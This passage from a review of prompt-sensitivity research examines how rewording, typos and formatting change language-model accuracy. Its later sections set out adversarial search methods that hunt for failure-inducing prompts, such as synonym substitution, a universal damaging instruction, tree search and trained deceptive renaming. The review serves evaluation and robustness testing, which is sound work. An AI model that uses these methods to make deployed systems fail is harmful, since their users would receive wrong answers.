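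The recipe is easy to follow, but it can give too few wordings. It draws the small sets from the same 100 wordings it treats as the truth, so their error falls to zero as $n$ approaches 100, even though there are many more possible wordings. For a standard deviation of 4 points, the recipe would give about 39 wordings, because it uses the 95th percentile of the deviations. The ordinary formula gives 62 for the same margin and confidence.

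The limit of 0.01 also barely constrains the variance estimate. The largest variance in the published results is 0.0051, or a standard deviation of about 7 points, so even an estimate of zero, meaning no prompt sensitivity, would fall within the limit. A tester who wants to measure the spread has to set a separate, much smaller limit for it.

Relying on a reference model is also risky, because Lior and colleagues found that the required number of wordings depends on both the model and the dataset. Llama-3.1-8B was a safe guide for Llama-3.3-70B because it needed more wordings. But if the reference has a standard deviation of 3 points and another model has one of 7, the second needs more than five times as many wordings.

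### What the average refers to

ReliableEval treats all meaning-preserving rewordings as equally likely, which in practice means all the rewordings the tester's software can generate. Suppose a pool contains 90 versions of a carefully written question that differ only in punctuation and layout, plus ten terse messages of the sort people type on a phone. The model gets 82% right on the careful versions and 62% on the terse ones, so its average over the pool is 80%. If half the real users write tersely, the average across all users is 72%, well outside a margin of 2 points around 80%.

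With logs of real use, the tester can correct this by weighting each group by its actual share: $0.5 \times 82 + 0.5 \times 62 = 72$. But if she drew sixteen wordings at random from the pool, only one or two would be terse, and half of her corrected average would depend on them, so she should divide the sample evenly between the groups from the start. The correction works only for differences she knows about and can recognise in the logs.

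PromptEval's 5% quantile measures performance on the worst templates in the pool, so it reflects how the model would perform for inexperienced users only if the pool contains prompts like theirs. A hundred templates written by skilled researchers could all be better than what a typical customer writes.

Sometimes the wordings a tester chooses are the right population to measure. A company that always inserts customers' data into one of four fixed templates can test all four, which eliminates sampling error from wording. It can weight each template's results by how often it uses that template.

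In open-ended use, however, each person usually types a question once, in one wording. An average of 80% could mean that every wording works 80% of the time, or that 80% of wordings always work and the rest always fail. In the second case, anyone who used a failing wording would get a wrong answer every time. Testing sixteen wordings would probably reveal a problem that common, but would almost certainly miss a wording that only one user in ten thousand types, and a harmful answer to that user would barely change the average.

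## How sensitive are current models to rewording?

Rewording a question in clear, fluent English lowers average accuracy by about one point or less for most of the models tested recently, although some individual answers change. Typing errors, stray spaces and odd formatting usually lower it more. Researchers disagree about how much of that larger drop comes from wrong answers and how much from marking software that fails to recognise correct ones.

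Early studies reported much larger effects. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) summarises two from 2024, both of which tested models that are now long out of date. Sclar and colleagues used FormatSpread, which varies only a prompt's formatting, such as separators, capital letters and spacing. They found accuracy gaps of up to 76 percentage points between formats with the same meaning. Mizrahi and colleagues varied the wording of instructions in more than 6.5 million test instances, covering 20 models and 39 tasks. They found that a different paraphrase could change both the models' scores and their ranking.

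### Brittlebench

The broadest recent test came out in March 2026, and its developers, most of them at Meta, revised it in October. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, altered the prompts of six multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, ARC, TruthfulQA, MathQA, GPQA and LogiQA. They tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and six open-weight models, which anyone can download, from the Llama and Qwen families. Their fifteen perturbations fall into four groups:

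- word-level changes: typing errors, missing common words such as "of", spaces around punctuation, runs of spaces at random points, merged words and split words
- padding: five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the text
- added text: a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase
- paraphrases by GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, with new vocabulary, new syntax or no set rule

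The table gives each model's accuracy on the original questions, then the percentage points it lost under the most damaging perturbation in each group, averaged over the six benchmarks. "None" means the model scored at least as well on every perturbed version as on the original.

| Model | Original accuracy (%) | Word-level | Padding | Added text | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.64 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
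| GPT-5 | 73.97 | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.53 | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.50 | 8.50 | 16.47 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.71 | 9.27 | 7.17 | 0.79 | 1.18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.41 | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.67 | 7.08 | 10.51 | 5.31 | None |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.48 | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | None |

Claude Opus 4.5 lost 6.49 points to random runs of spaces, the word-level change that hurt it most, and 4.28 to typing errors, but only 0.38 to the worst paraphrase. GPT-5 lost 9.32 points to typing errors and 5.66 to paraphrases that changed the syntax. These estimates depend heavily on the choice of benchmarks. When Romanou and colleagues resampled the six benchmarks, the 95% interval ran from 4.2 to 10.1 for Claude's 6.49-point loss and from 4.1 to 17.2 for GPT-5's 9.32-point loss.

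GPT-5 lost at least 3.5 points from every change except padding, including 4.0 from a persona, 3.7 from spaces around punctuation and 4.6 from a free paraphrase. Because such different changes led to similar losses, the cause may lie outside the wording, for example in an update to the service between the original run and the later ones. Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once, so they cannot rule this out. They also ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and its losses could be smaller with more reasoning.

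The typing errors were much denser than most people's. At the software's default settings, each word has a 50% chance of being selected for errors, and each character in a selected word has a 50% chance of changing. The software does not change equations. A 9-point loss under these conditions doesn't mean that a single typo would lower the score by 9 points.

### Did the questions keep their meaning?

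Romanou and colleagues used GPT-5 to check whether their perturbations preserved meaning. It judged 2,400 questions altered by the four riskiest perturbations (typing errors, missing common words, merged words and split words) and rejected five, or 0.2%. In one type of failure, a split in "greater than" damaged the logic of the question.

Their human check is less reassuring. Three experts labelled 35 questions for each combination of benchmark and perturbation, 840 in all, and the GPT-5 judge agreed with them 94% of the time. Since the judge rejected almost nothing, the experts must have rejected about 6% of the questions. If 6% of all the altered questions were unanswerable, a model that had scored 79% and could only guess among four options on those would lose about 3 points ($0.06 \times (79 - 25) = 3.2$), which is most of what Claude lost to typing errors. Invalid questions can't explain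 its loss from runs of spaces, because spaces remove no information.

The code results are less convincing as tests of rewording. On HumanEval, where a model completes a short program, word-level changes cut Qwen3 32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9% and Llama 3.3 70B's from 47.6% to 1.8%. The models copied the errors into their programs, producing lines such as "return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)". A space inside a name changes what a program means, so these perturbations don't preserve meaning in code. On GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, the effects varied by model. Padding cut Qwen3 32B's score from 65% to 20%, while added text raised Llama 3.3 70B's from 54% to 66%.

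### The headline figures

Romanou and colleagues say in their abstract that average performance falls by up to about 21%, but they don't tie this figure to a particular result. The closest are Llama 3.1 8B's loss of 21.61 points when quotation marks surrounded the text and Llama 3.3 70B's average loss of 21.29 on HumanEval. Qwen3 8B had larger losses, of 27.34 points with quotation marks when the prompt also contained worked examples, and of about 45% on MMLU under some pairs of perturbations. Averaged over the four losses in the table, the drop was much smaller for the commercial models, at 2.58 points for Claude and 5.13 for GPT-5.

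They also report that a single perturbation changed the relative ranking of models in 63% of cases. This figure covers only the six open-weight models and counts any change of order, even a swap between two neighbours, which gives a rank correlation of 0.94 (1 means the same order). Without worked examples in the prompt, the average correlation between the original and new rankings was 0.80 to 0.91 for most perturbations, but only 0.67 for added quotation marks and 0.63 for added line breaks. These two kinds of padding therefore reshuffled the models, while most other perturbations moved one or two of them slightly.

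Some of the changes in model rankings may be due to chance, since models with nearly equal scores can change places from one run to the next. With worked examples in the prompt, even the mildest perturbations changed the rankings on about half of the benchmarks, though one of these, spaces around punctuation, changed no open-weight model's average accuracy by more than 1.3 points. The study used single runs, so it can't show how often rankings changed by chance.

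The fifteen perturbations accounted for about half of the variance in correctness for most open-weight models and over a quarter for the commercial ones. Romanou and colleagues treat these figures as upper bounds because the shares include decoding randomness. The shares also depend on which perturbations the tester chooses, and harsher ones would raise them.

### Wrong answers or unread answers?

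Some of the losses seem to come from how the answers were scored. Romanou and colleagues told the models to put the chosen letter inside an answer tag, and their software read only the tag. With worked examples and quotation marks, Llama 3.1 8B scored 10.67%, far below the 25% expected from random guessing on four-option questions. This suggests that many replies had no answer inside the tag.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that rigid marking causes much of the sensitivity reported in published studies. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each and marked the results in two ways. Traditional marking either compares the probabilities a model gives to the listed answers or extracts an answer from the reply by fixed rules. In the other method, a language model receives the question, the correct answer and the reply, and judges whether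 the reply matches.

On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 under traditional marking ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (Hua and colleagues also report a range of 17 points with the judge, but this is probably a misprint for 1.7, because twelve scores with a range of 17 would have a standard deviation of at least 3.5.) A second judge from another company gave almost the same scores. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the traditional software can recognise equivalent expressions, and sensitivity was similarly low under both methods.

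The judge stabilised rankings less consistently. Among the four open-weight models, the average correlation between rankings under different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92 on ARC-Challenge but only from 0.15 to 0.50 on GPQA.

Hua and colleagues also asked people to mark 3,600 answers, from 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either all right or all wrong, which they take as evidence that templates hardly matter. For the other 27%, the model was right under some templates and wrong under others. On GPQA, that share was 48%. These shares count any change across 12 templates, so the effect of a single change of template is smaller. The published agreement statistic implies that two templates picked at random give different results on at most about 9% of questions. Gains and losses of that size can cancel almost completely in a benchmark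 average.

### How far the two studies conflict

| | Romanou and colleagues | Hua and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What changed | Mostly the text of the question, including typing errors | The instructions, the option labels and the way of asking for an answer |
| Marking | Software reads a letter from a tag | Traditional marking compared with a language model as judge |
| Runs per version | One | One |
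| Newest models | GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Typical result | Large losses from noise, small ones from paraphrase | Stable averages once a judge marks the replies |

Clean paraphrases do little damage to most models' average scores. In *Brittlebench*, seven of the eight models lost about a point or less, and two of those, both Llama models, scored higher with every type of paraphrase. The exception was GPT-5, which lost 5.66 points. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* reports a smaller check of 262 accepted paraphrases, which found no statistically reliable change in how often four models put the same problem first.

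Hua and colleagues did not test typing errors or broken words, so their results cannot show that the losses from these changes are due to how answers were marked. A model may instead misread a garbled question and give a clear but wrong answer.

The real conflict is over padding and other format changes. Re-marking the existing *Brittlebench* replies with a judge would do much to settle it. Romanou and colleagues retested Claude Opus 4.5 on typing errors, missing words and extra spaces, this time leaving out questions where the software could not extract an answer. The average loss was 2.8 points, compared with 5.1 for the same kinds of change in the main results. Leaving out those questions may explain part of the difference, but the retest also pooled all the questions, which gives large benchmarks more weight.

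Whether an unread answer should count as a failure depends on the use. A person can still understand "The answer is C" outside the tag, but a hospital program that expects the letter inside the tag may stop working.

Marking by probabilities can also hide sensitivity. Sadrieh points out that it checks only whether the right answer ranks highest, so the model's free-text replies could vary widely without affecting the score. When Sadrieh marked the same models both ways, the gap between the best and worst templates was smaller with probabilities than with Rouge-L, which measures how much a reply's wording overlaps with a reference answer. Hua and colleagues found the opposite for Gemma 2. Rouge-L can penalise a correct answer for using unexpected words, so the comparison doesn't show which method measures sensitivity more accurately.

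The wording of the listed answers matters too, even for large models. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* tested four open-weight models with 70 to 120 billion parameters in English and Spanish, using probability marking. Scoring each answer by its best paraphrase narrowed the gap between the English and Spanish scores, so part of that gap came from phrasing.

### Everyday instructions

Unlike most benchmark questions, many requests to a chatbot have no single right answer. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) took 12,000 instructions for tasks such as coding, creative writing and mathematics. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote ten variants of each, which made 132,000 prompts including the originals. Qwen-plus answered them, and Grok 4 Fast scored the replies from 1 to 100 for accuracy, relevance and other qualities.

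They found that instructions with a higher average score had a smaller standard deviation across the eleven versions. A straight line through the results explains 70% of the variation, and they call this a scaling law. The pattern is partly arithmetic, because one bad reply lowers the average and raises the spread, whatever caused it. If all eleven versions of an instruction score 93, the standard deviation is 0. If one of them scores 40 instead, the average falls to 88 and the standard deviation rises to 15.

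The variants also go well beyond rewording. Some insert unrelated history or fiction, and others add ambiguity with words such as "roughly", which may call for a different reply. Xie and colleagues ran each prompt once, on one model, so their figures also include variation from random decoding.

Their attempt to reduce the variation is more useful. A program rewrote vague requests in technical terms and added explicit directions, for example turning "fix the code" into a request to debug it against syntax standards. Variation on coding tasks fell by 40.7%. This fits the earlier finding by Pecher and colleagues that underspecified prompts produce much of the apparent sensitivity. But the rewritten prompts also add requirements, so some of the improvement comes from narrowing the task.

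### Medical questions

*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) tested GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and three specialised biomedical models on reworded medical exam questions. It replaced medical terms with synonyms, such as "pyrexia" for "fever", and separately rearranged sentences. The models were usually robust to synonyms but often failed when the sentence structure changed. One question described a 72-year-old smoker with a cough, wheezing and a barrel chest. When the question was reworded with synonyms, the model still diagnosed chronic obstructive pulmonary disease but used the wrong labels in its output. When the sentence structure changed, it diagnosed pulmonary edema.

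This result contrasts with the small effect of new syntax on most models in *Brittlebench*, but it comes from much older models. The perturbations also need closer checking. One example replaces "auscultation" (listening to the body) with "stethoscope" (the instrument used to do it). The software treated the two as equivalent because their word vectors are similar.

CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* describes a randomised trial in *Nature Medicine* in which over 1,200 British participants received a detailed medical scenario, and some discussed it with a model such as ChatGPT or Llama. The chatbot users chose the right course of action less than half of the time and identified the condition in about 34% of cases, no better than people who used their normal methods, mainly Google. When the researchers entered the full scenario themselves, the models gave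 the correct diagnosis 94% of the time.

About half of the mistakes appeared to come from users, who often left out important symptoms, so the gap between 34% and 94% can't be attributed to wording. One participant mentioned severe stomach pains but not their location or frequency, and the model suggested indigestion instead of gallstones.

Another pair of conversations comes closer to a rewording test. Two participants had the same scenario, with a bad headache, light sensitivity and a stiff neck, and described it slightly differently. In one conversation the chatbot treated the problem as minor, and in the other it sent the user to the emergency room. These symptoms can indicate a life-threatening condition. But each conversation happened only once, and the same words might also have led to different advice if repeated. The trial used models that are no longer current, and OpenAI told the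 reporter that its newer ones are about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question. Such questions could bring out symptoms that users leave out, even if the models remained just as sensitive to wording.

### Agents

An agent may take dozens of actions after reading one instruction, so an early misunderstanding can affect every later action. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents based on 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used 165 research and file-handling tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each task.

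They measure prompt robustness as

$$R_{\text{prompt}} = \min\left(\frac{\text{accuracy on paraphrases}}{\text{accuracy on the originals}},\ 1\right).$$

An agent that completes 80% of the original tasks and 72% of the paraphrased ones scores 0.9 for robustness to paraphrase. These scores varied substantially between models, and the latest models generally showed modest improvements. By contrast, most agents coped well when the testers made tools fail or changed the format of data. Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents handle technical faults better than rephrased requests.

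The formula can miss large changes in behaviour. If an agent completes half the tasks in their original wording and only the other half when they are reworded, its accuracy is 50% both times and it scores a perfect 1. The cap at 1 also biases scores downward, because random variation can push the ratio above or below 1 but only the shortfalls count. An agent completely unaffected by wording would therefore score slightly under 1 on average. With 26 airline tasks, this bias and the uncertainty could be considerable.

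Agents' results also vary a great deal when the wording stays the same. Rabanser and colleagues repeated each task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it, and agents often completed a task on some runs but not others. Their consistency score for a task is $(2p - 1)^2$, where $p$ is the share of successful runs, so an agent that succeeds four times out of five scores only 0.36. Some failures on reworded tasks would therefore have occurred with the original wording too.

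### Do larger models and more reasoning help?

Model size helps with some changes much more than others. In *Brittlebench*, Llama 3.1 8B lost twice as many points to padding as the 70B version, and nearly three times as many to added text. The difference was small for word-level changes, where the 8B model lost 9.42 points and the 70B model lost 7.08, and all six open-weight models fell within that range. The Qwen family shows no steady trend with size, since the 8B model lost more than twice as many points to padding as the 4B model.

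Older evidence gave less support to the idea that larger models are less sensitive to rewording. Sadrieh cites results from Cao and colleagues in which the standard deviation across prompts rose slightly, from 0.133 for the 7B version of Llama 2 to 0.156 for the 70B version. In Sadrieh's own experiments, scores for the same example varied less between templates in 8-billion-parameter models than in models about a tenth of that size. But he trained the small models in full and only a few added parameters in the large ones, so size may not be the only cause. Rabanser and colleagues also report that robustness generally improves with size, although smaller agents were often at least as consistent as larger ones when they repeated a task.

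Reasoning has only a small measured benefit. Romanou and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.5's answers with and without chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its steps before answering. Accuracy on the original questions rose from 92.0% to 93.0%. Noise lowered accuracy by 2.79 points without the written steps and 2.38 points with them. This 0.41-point difference is statistically significant because the experiment was very large, but most of the loss remained. Noise also made the written reasoning slightly worse, according to a GPT-5 judge, which may limit how much reasoning can help.

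Rabanser and colleagues found that reasoning models were generally more reliable than others, but their overall score combines robustness with consistency and predictability, so this result doesn't establish that reasoning models are less sensitive to rewording. They also tested GPT-5.2 at two reasoning settings, but results from one model aren't enough to tell whether more built-in reasoning generally reduces that sensitivity. Comparing reasoning settings would be particularly useful for GPT-5, because *Brittlebench* tested it at its minimal setting.

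### Can training make answers more consistent?

The simplest way to reduce sensitivity to rewording is to train a model on several wordings of each example. Sadrieh compared this with more elaborate methods on two Llama and two Qwen models, using 48 training datasets and 11 test datasets of tasks not seen in training. People wrote the prompt templates, which avoids the uniform style of model-written paraphrases. Mixing the templates at random raised the average Rouge-L score by 1.4 to 4.1 points compared with training on one template, but did not reliably reduce the variation between wordings.

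A more direct approach adds a penalty during training whenever two wordings of the same example produce different output probabilities. One such method, PPCL, gave the best results on Llama 3.1 8B but did worse than training on a single template on both Qwen models. Sadrieh's explanation is that the Qwen models learned to be consistent on the training tasks but not on new ones.

His own methods change how the model combines what it learns from different wordings. During training, each wording produces a gradient, which gives an adjustment for every parameter. For 57% of the parameters in the smaller Llama model, at least two wordings gave adjustments in opposite directions. If three wordings would change a parameter by 3, 2 and −1, ordinary training averages them and gets 1.33. The method Prompt-TIES first discards the smallest adjustments, then finds the majority direction for each parameter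 and averages only the values that agree with it. In this example, it averages 3 and 2 and gets 2.5.

On the two small models, Prompt-TIES and a related method roughly halved the variation between wordings of the same example. This advantage disappeared on the 8-billion-parameter models, possibly because the less resource-intensive method used to train them represents adjustments in a way that makes them hard to combine one parameter at a time. The methods also did little to improve results on the worst templates. Across everything tested, the gap between the best and worst templates was still between 34% and 57% of the average score, depending on the model.

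Greater consistency doesn't guarantee better answers. Sadrieh examined six cause-and-effect questions on which an ordinarily trained model had been especially erratic. With Prompt-TIES, the model gave the same answer under every template for four of the questions, but for one of those four, that answer was wrong.

### Models released since mid-2026

No dedicated study of rewording appears to cover the models released since mid-2026, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, so the figures for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 may not apply to their successors.

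*AlienBench* includes a preliminary side check of how rewording a prompt affects creative writing. Four recent models described an alien creature from the original prompt and five paraphrases, with ten responses per paraphrase. Descriptions scored higher the further the creature departed from familiar forms.

| Model | Original prompt | Lowest of six wordings | Highest of six wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
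| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.26 | 3.80 | 6.57 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.07 | 2.13 | 5.07 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 2.16 | 1.80 | 3.43 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.20 | 3.20 | 5.40 |

GPT-6 Astra ranked last of the four models when asked what the creature looks like and how it lives, but first when asked to "envision" a creature on an "alien world". Ten responses are too few to measure each score precisely, but one paraphrase raised all four models' scores by 1.0 to 2.3 points, which is unlikely to be chance alone. Creative tasks may be unusually sensitive to rewording because the prompt leaves so much open, and this one has no wrong answers, so these results can't show whether the same models would change a drug dose or a diagnosis after a similar rewording.

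## What does searching for damaging inputs add to random sampling?

Most of the recent studies of rewording tried between five and fifteen versions of each prompt, too few to find a rare weakness. Suppose that one rewording in 10,000 makes a model fail. A tester who draws $N$ rewordings independently finds at least one failure with probability

$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^N.$$

If one prompt in 10,000 causes a failure, a tester who draws 1,000 prompts at random has about a 9.5% chance of seeing at least one failure, and she needs about 30,000 draws to raise that chance to 95%. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) points out that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of prompts, while deployed models process billions a day. At one failure in 10,000, every million requests would produce about 100 failures.

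Random sampling also doesn't use earlier results to choose new inputs. If a new wording cuts the probability of the right answer from 98% to 60%, that drop may show the tester where to look next, but it has no effect on the next random draw. Adversarial search looks for failures by choosing each new test input based on earlier outputs or the model's internals.

### The search loop

Take the earlier question about the dose of paracetamol for a 20 kg child, where the right answer is 250 mg. A search for a damaging version of it has six parts:

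- the objective: make the model give any answer other than 250 mg
- the permitted changes: synonyms for ordinary words, with numbers, units and the drug's name left alone
- the proposal step: list the possible synonyms for one word
- the scoring step: run the model on each new version and record the probability it gives to "250"
- the selection step: keep the version with the lowest probability and go on to another word
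- the stopping rule: stop at the first wrong answer, or after 500 runs

If ten words have five synonyms each, there are $6^{10}$ versions of the question, or about 60 million. Testing the synonyms one word at a time takes only 50 runs.

How much the search helps depends on whether individual changes affect the score. Suppose three particular synonyms together cause a wrong answer. If each of them alone slightly lowers the probability of the correct answer, the search will collect them one by one. But if that probability stays at 98% until all three are present, the search can't tell which changes to keep, and random sampling would work better. One version in 216 contains all three synonyms, so a few hundred random draws would probably find one.

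### Word substitution

TextFooler, the program whose doubtful synonyms Morris and colleagues examined, is an early example of this loop. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced it to test classifiers, which give each possible label a score. TextFooler first deletes each word in turn to measure how much it affects the right label's score. Starting with the most important word, it looks up to 50 synonyms and discards those that are a different part of speech or change the sentence too much, according to a similarity score. If any remaining synonym changes the classifier's answer, the program picks the one that keeps the sentence closest to the original and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the synonym that lowers the right label's score most and moves on to the next word.

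On short film reviews, TextFooler cut the accuracy of BERT, a leading model at the time, from 86.0% to 11.5% by replacing about one word in six with a synonym. It needed an average of 166 queries per review, a tiny fraction of the roughly $10^{34}$ versions that 50 synonyms for each of 20 words would allow. For reviews averaging 215 words, it needed 1,134 queries.

These figures overstate the weakness, because stricter checks on meaning and grammar later ruled out most of the program's successes. The method also needs a score for every label, but a chatbot may return only text. A tester would then have to run each version several times to estimate how often the answer is wrong.

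### One damaging instruction for many questions

TextFooler looks for a new change for every example, while PromptRobust (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) looks for one change to an instruction that does damage across a whole dataset. PromptRobust was formerly called PromptBench. That name now refers to a software library, presented in *PromptBench* (2023), which includes the same seven ways of changing a prompt.

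For an instruction $P$ and a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of questions $x$ with right answers $y$, the search looks for the change $\delta$, from a permitted set $\mathcal{C}$, that solves

$$\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{C}} \sum_{(x, y) \in \mathcal{D}} \mathcal{L}\big(f([P + \delta, x]), y\big).$$

Here $[P + \delta, x]$ is the changed instruction followed by the question, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is larger when the model's answer is worse. This objective suits a company that puts the same instruction in front of every customer's question. The search takes many model runs because the tester has to try each candidate on many questions. Zhu and colleagues needed about 100 passes through a dataset per search, or 100,000 runs for 1,000 questions.

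Two of the seven methods introduce spelling errors, two replace words (one of them is TextFooler), two append irrelevant text such as "and true is true", and one imitates the English of non-native speakers. Replacing words did the most damage, lowering performance by an average of 31% and 33% relative to the original. (The paper's introduction gives 39%.) Spelling errors lowered it by 17% and 21%, and irrelevant text by 11% and 12%. Zhu and colleagues started from the instructions that worked best for each model, so a typical instruction would have had less performance to lose.

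ChatGPT lost 18% on average and GPT-4 lost 8%, though all the models tested are now long out of date. The two figures aren't comparable, because searching against GPT-4 would have cost too much and Zhu and colleagues instead gave it the instructions that had damaged ChatGPT. The 8% shows how well ChatGPT's weaknesses carried over to GPT-4, and a search against GPT-4 itself could have found worse.

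### Tree search

A search that always keeps the best change so far can reach a dead end, because the first change it keeps may rule out a more damaging combination. Tree search keeps several lines open. Each branch is a sequence of changes, and the program divides its runs between branches that have already produced bad results and branches it has hardly tried. A common rule gives branch $i$ the priority

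$$\bar r_i + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_i}},$$

where $\bar r_i$ is the average damage found there so far, $n_i$ is the number of visits to the branch, $N$ is the number of visits to all branches, and $c$ sets how much the search favours the unfamiliar. With $c = 0.5$, a branch with average damage 0.6 after 50 visits has a priority of 0.74, and one with average damage 0.3 after two visits has a priority of 1.00. The search tries the second branch next.

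*ProbeLLM* (2026) makes the same trade-off when it generates new test questions. *Adaptive Distraction* (2025) searches for distracting text to add to a question and discourages long chains of additions.

Engineers have used a tree search method called adaptive stress testing to test aircraft collision avoidance and self-driving cars. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) explains that the method looks for the most likely path to a failure, so that engineers learn first about the failures that matter most in practice. *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations* applied it to language models that drive a simulated car. This version looks for unstable or harmful decisions and treats every sensor as equally likely to fail, although a tester could change the scoring to reflect how often each one does.

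They freeze the simulation at one moment and ask the model to choose among five actions, such as accelerating or changing lane. The search can make nine changes to the prompt:

- ask for conservative driving, or for aggressive driving
- remove the data on position, speed, acceleration or lane
- remove the worked examples
- add noise to the sensor readings
- shuffle the order of the details

Every prompt includes one driving style and at least one kind of sensor data, so these changes allow $2 \times 15 \times 8 = 240$ different prompts. The model answers each prompt five times. One version of the search measures how varied the answers are by their entropy, which is zero if all five agree, and rewards each change by how much it increases the entropy.

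Chakraborty and colleagues tested three small models, Llama 3.2 3B, Dolphin 3.0 8B and Qwen 3.0 8B, at 20 moments each. They compared a search of all 240 prompts with two searches that visited only about 60. In the full search, 46% of the prompts produced at least three different actions in five answers, compared with 45% and 47% in the smaller searches. They conclude that the smaller searches can stand in for the full one.

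That is a fair conclusion about describing a model, but these figures are no evidence that the search is good at finding unstable prompts. If it had steered towards them, they should have made up a larger share of the quarter it visited than of the whole space. About 46% of the prompts in a random quarter would also have been unstable. The space is also too small to need much searching. Chakraborty and colleagues set up a comparison with random choice on Qwen, using about 120 prompts per method, or about half the space. A random half contains half of the unstable prompts on average, so even a perfect search could find only twice as many.

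Many of the changes also remove information. A different action may be justified when lane data is missing, so an unstable answer is a warning to the engineer but not necessarily a mistake by the model.

### Random and searched changes compared

Obadinma and Zhu (2026) made a more demanding comparison in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*. They gave models simple planning puzzles, such as fetching a key to open a door or stacking blocks, and replaced the names of the actions and objects. The prompt still defined what every action did, and they used a conventional solver to check that every renamed puzzle had a solution.

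The new names were either random English words or suggestions from a small language model told to be deceptive. Obadinma and Zhu used that model both before and after training that rewarded it for names that made a planner fail. The table shows how often two reasoning models produced a working plan.

| Puzzle and model | Original names | Random words | Untrained model's names | Trained model's names |
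|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlock a door, DeepSeek-R1 | 83% | 73% | 63% | 14% |
| Unlock a door, o4-mini | 93% | 57% | 70% | 16% |
| Go to an object, DeepSeek-R1 | 97% | 94% | 57% | 29% |
| Go to an object, o4-mini | 100% | 94% | 77% | 60% |
| Stack blocks, DeepSeek-R1 | 89% | 56% | 55% | 33% |
| Stack blocks, o4-mini | 92% | 44% | 72% | 40% |

In the first row, a tester using only random words would have reported a loss of 10 percentage points, compared with 69 using the trained model. In the last row, the search added only 4 points to the loss from random words. How much a search adds therefore depends on the task and the model, and the tester can't know it in advance.

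The training used a third model, DeepSeek-V3.2, because running R1 thousands of times would have cost too much. The names still worked on R1 and on o4-mini, which comes from a different company. Few users would choose names this misleading, so the 14% reflects a bad case rather than ordinary use.

### Best and worst paraphrases

A tester can also look for the worst case among ordinary paraphrases. In *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write ten paraphrases of each request in a test set, which people then corrected. Each reply's score was its estimated chance of beating GPT-4's reply. For Llama-2-70B-chat, another outdated model, the average score was 29.18%. Counting only the best of the eleven wordings of each request, including the original, the score was 54.86%. Counting only the worst, it was 9.38%, a gap of 45.48 points.

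This gap grows with the number of wordings the tester tries. If the scores for one request follow a normal distribution, the expected distance between the best and the worst is about 3.2 standard deviations with eleven wordings and 5.0 with a hundred. The average standard deviation here was 15.61 points, so the expected gap with eleven wordings is about 50 points. Decoding randomness can also widen the gap, since the lowest of eleven noisy scores will be low even if the wording makes no difference.

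The worst wording for one model was seldom the worst for another. Three Llama models had the same worst wording for 2% of the requests, compared with 0.8% expected by chance, so a tester can't rely on a list of bad wordings collected from an older model.

In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how often recent models replied with exactly the requested number of words. Eleven models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, complied 49.2% of the time with instructions like "Answer using exactly eight words", but only 18.7% of the time with instructions like "Use no word count except eight". Each figure averages three runs of 100 tasks on every model, so the 30.5-point gap is not the result of picking out unlucky replies. A second set of runs with the first instruction gave 49.5%. Claude Opus 4.8 ranked first with the plain wording and fifth with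 the worst one.

Awkward English explains only some of the lower compliance. Five people all read "Your answer should have no length other than eight words" as a demand for exactly eight words, yet compliance was 12.2 points lower than with the plain instruction. Zhan and colleagues wrote their wordings in advance and did not search for worse ones, and they warn that the worst result depends on the set of wordings chosen.

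*Hallucination-R1* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) searched for damaging inputs by training a small model to write paraphrases that keep the meaning of a factual question but lead to wrong answers. On one set of simple questions that GPT-5 had answered correctly, a single paraphrase led to a wrong answer 9.9% of the time, and at least one of five did so 26.0% of the time. If every question were equally fragile, at least one of five independent paraphrases would have led to a wrong answer 41% of the time, so the failures cluster on certain questions. Some of these failures might also have occurred if GPT-5 had answered the original question again.

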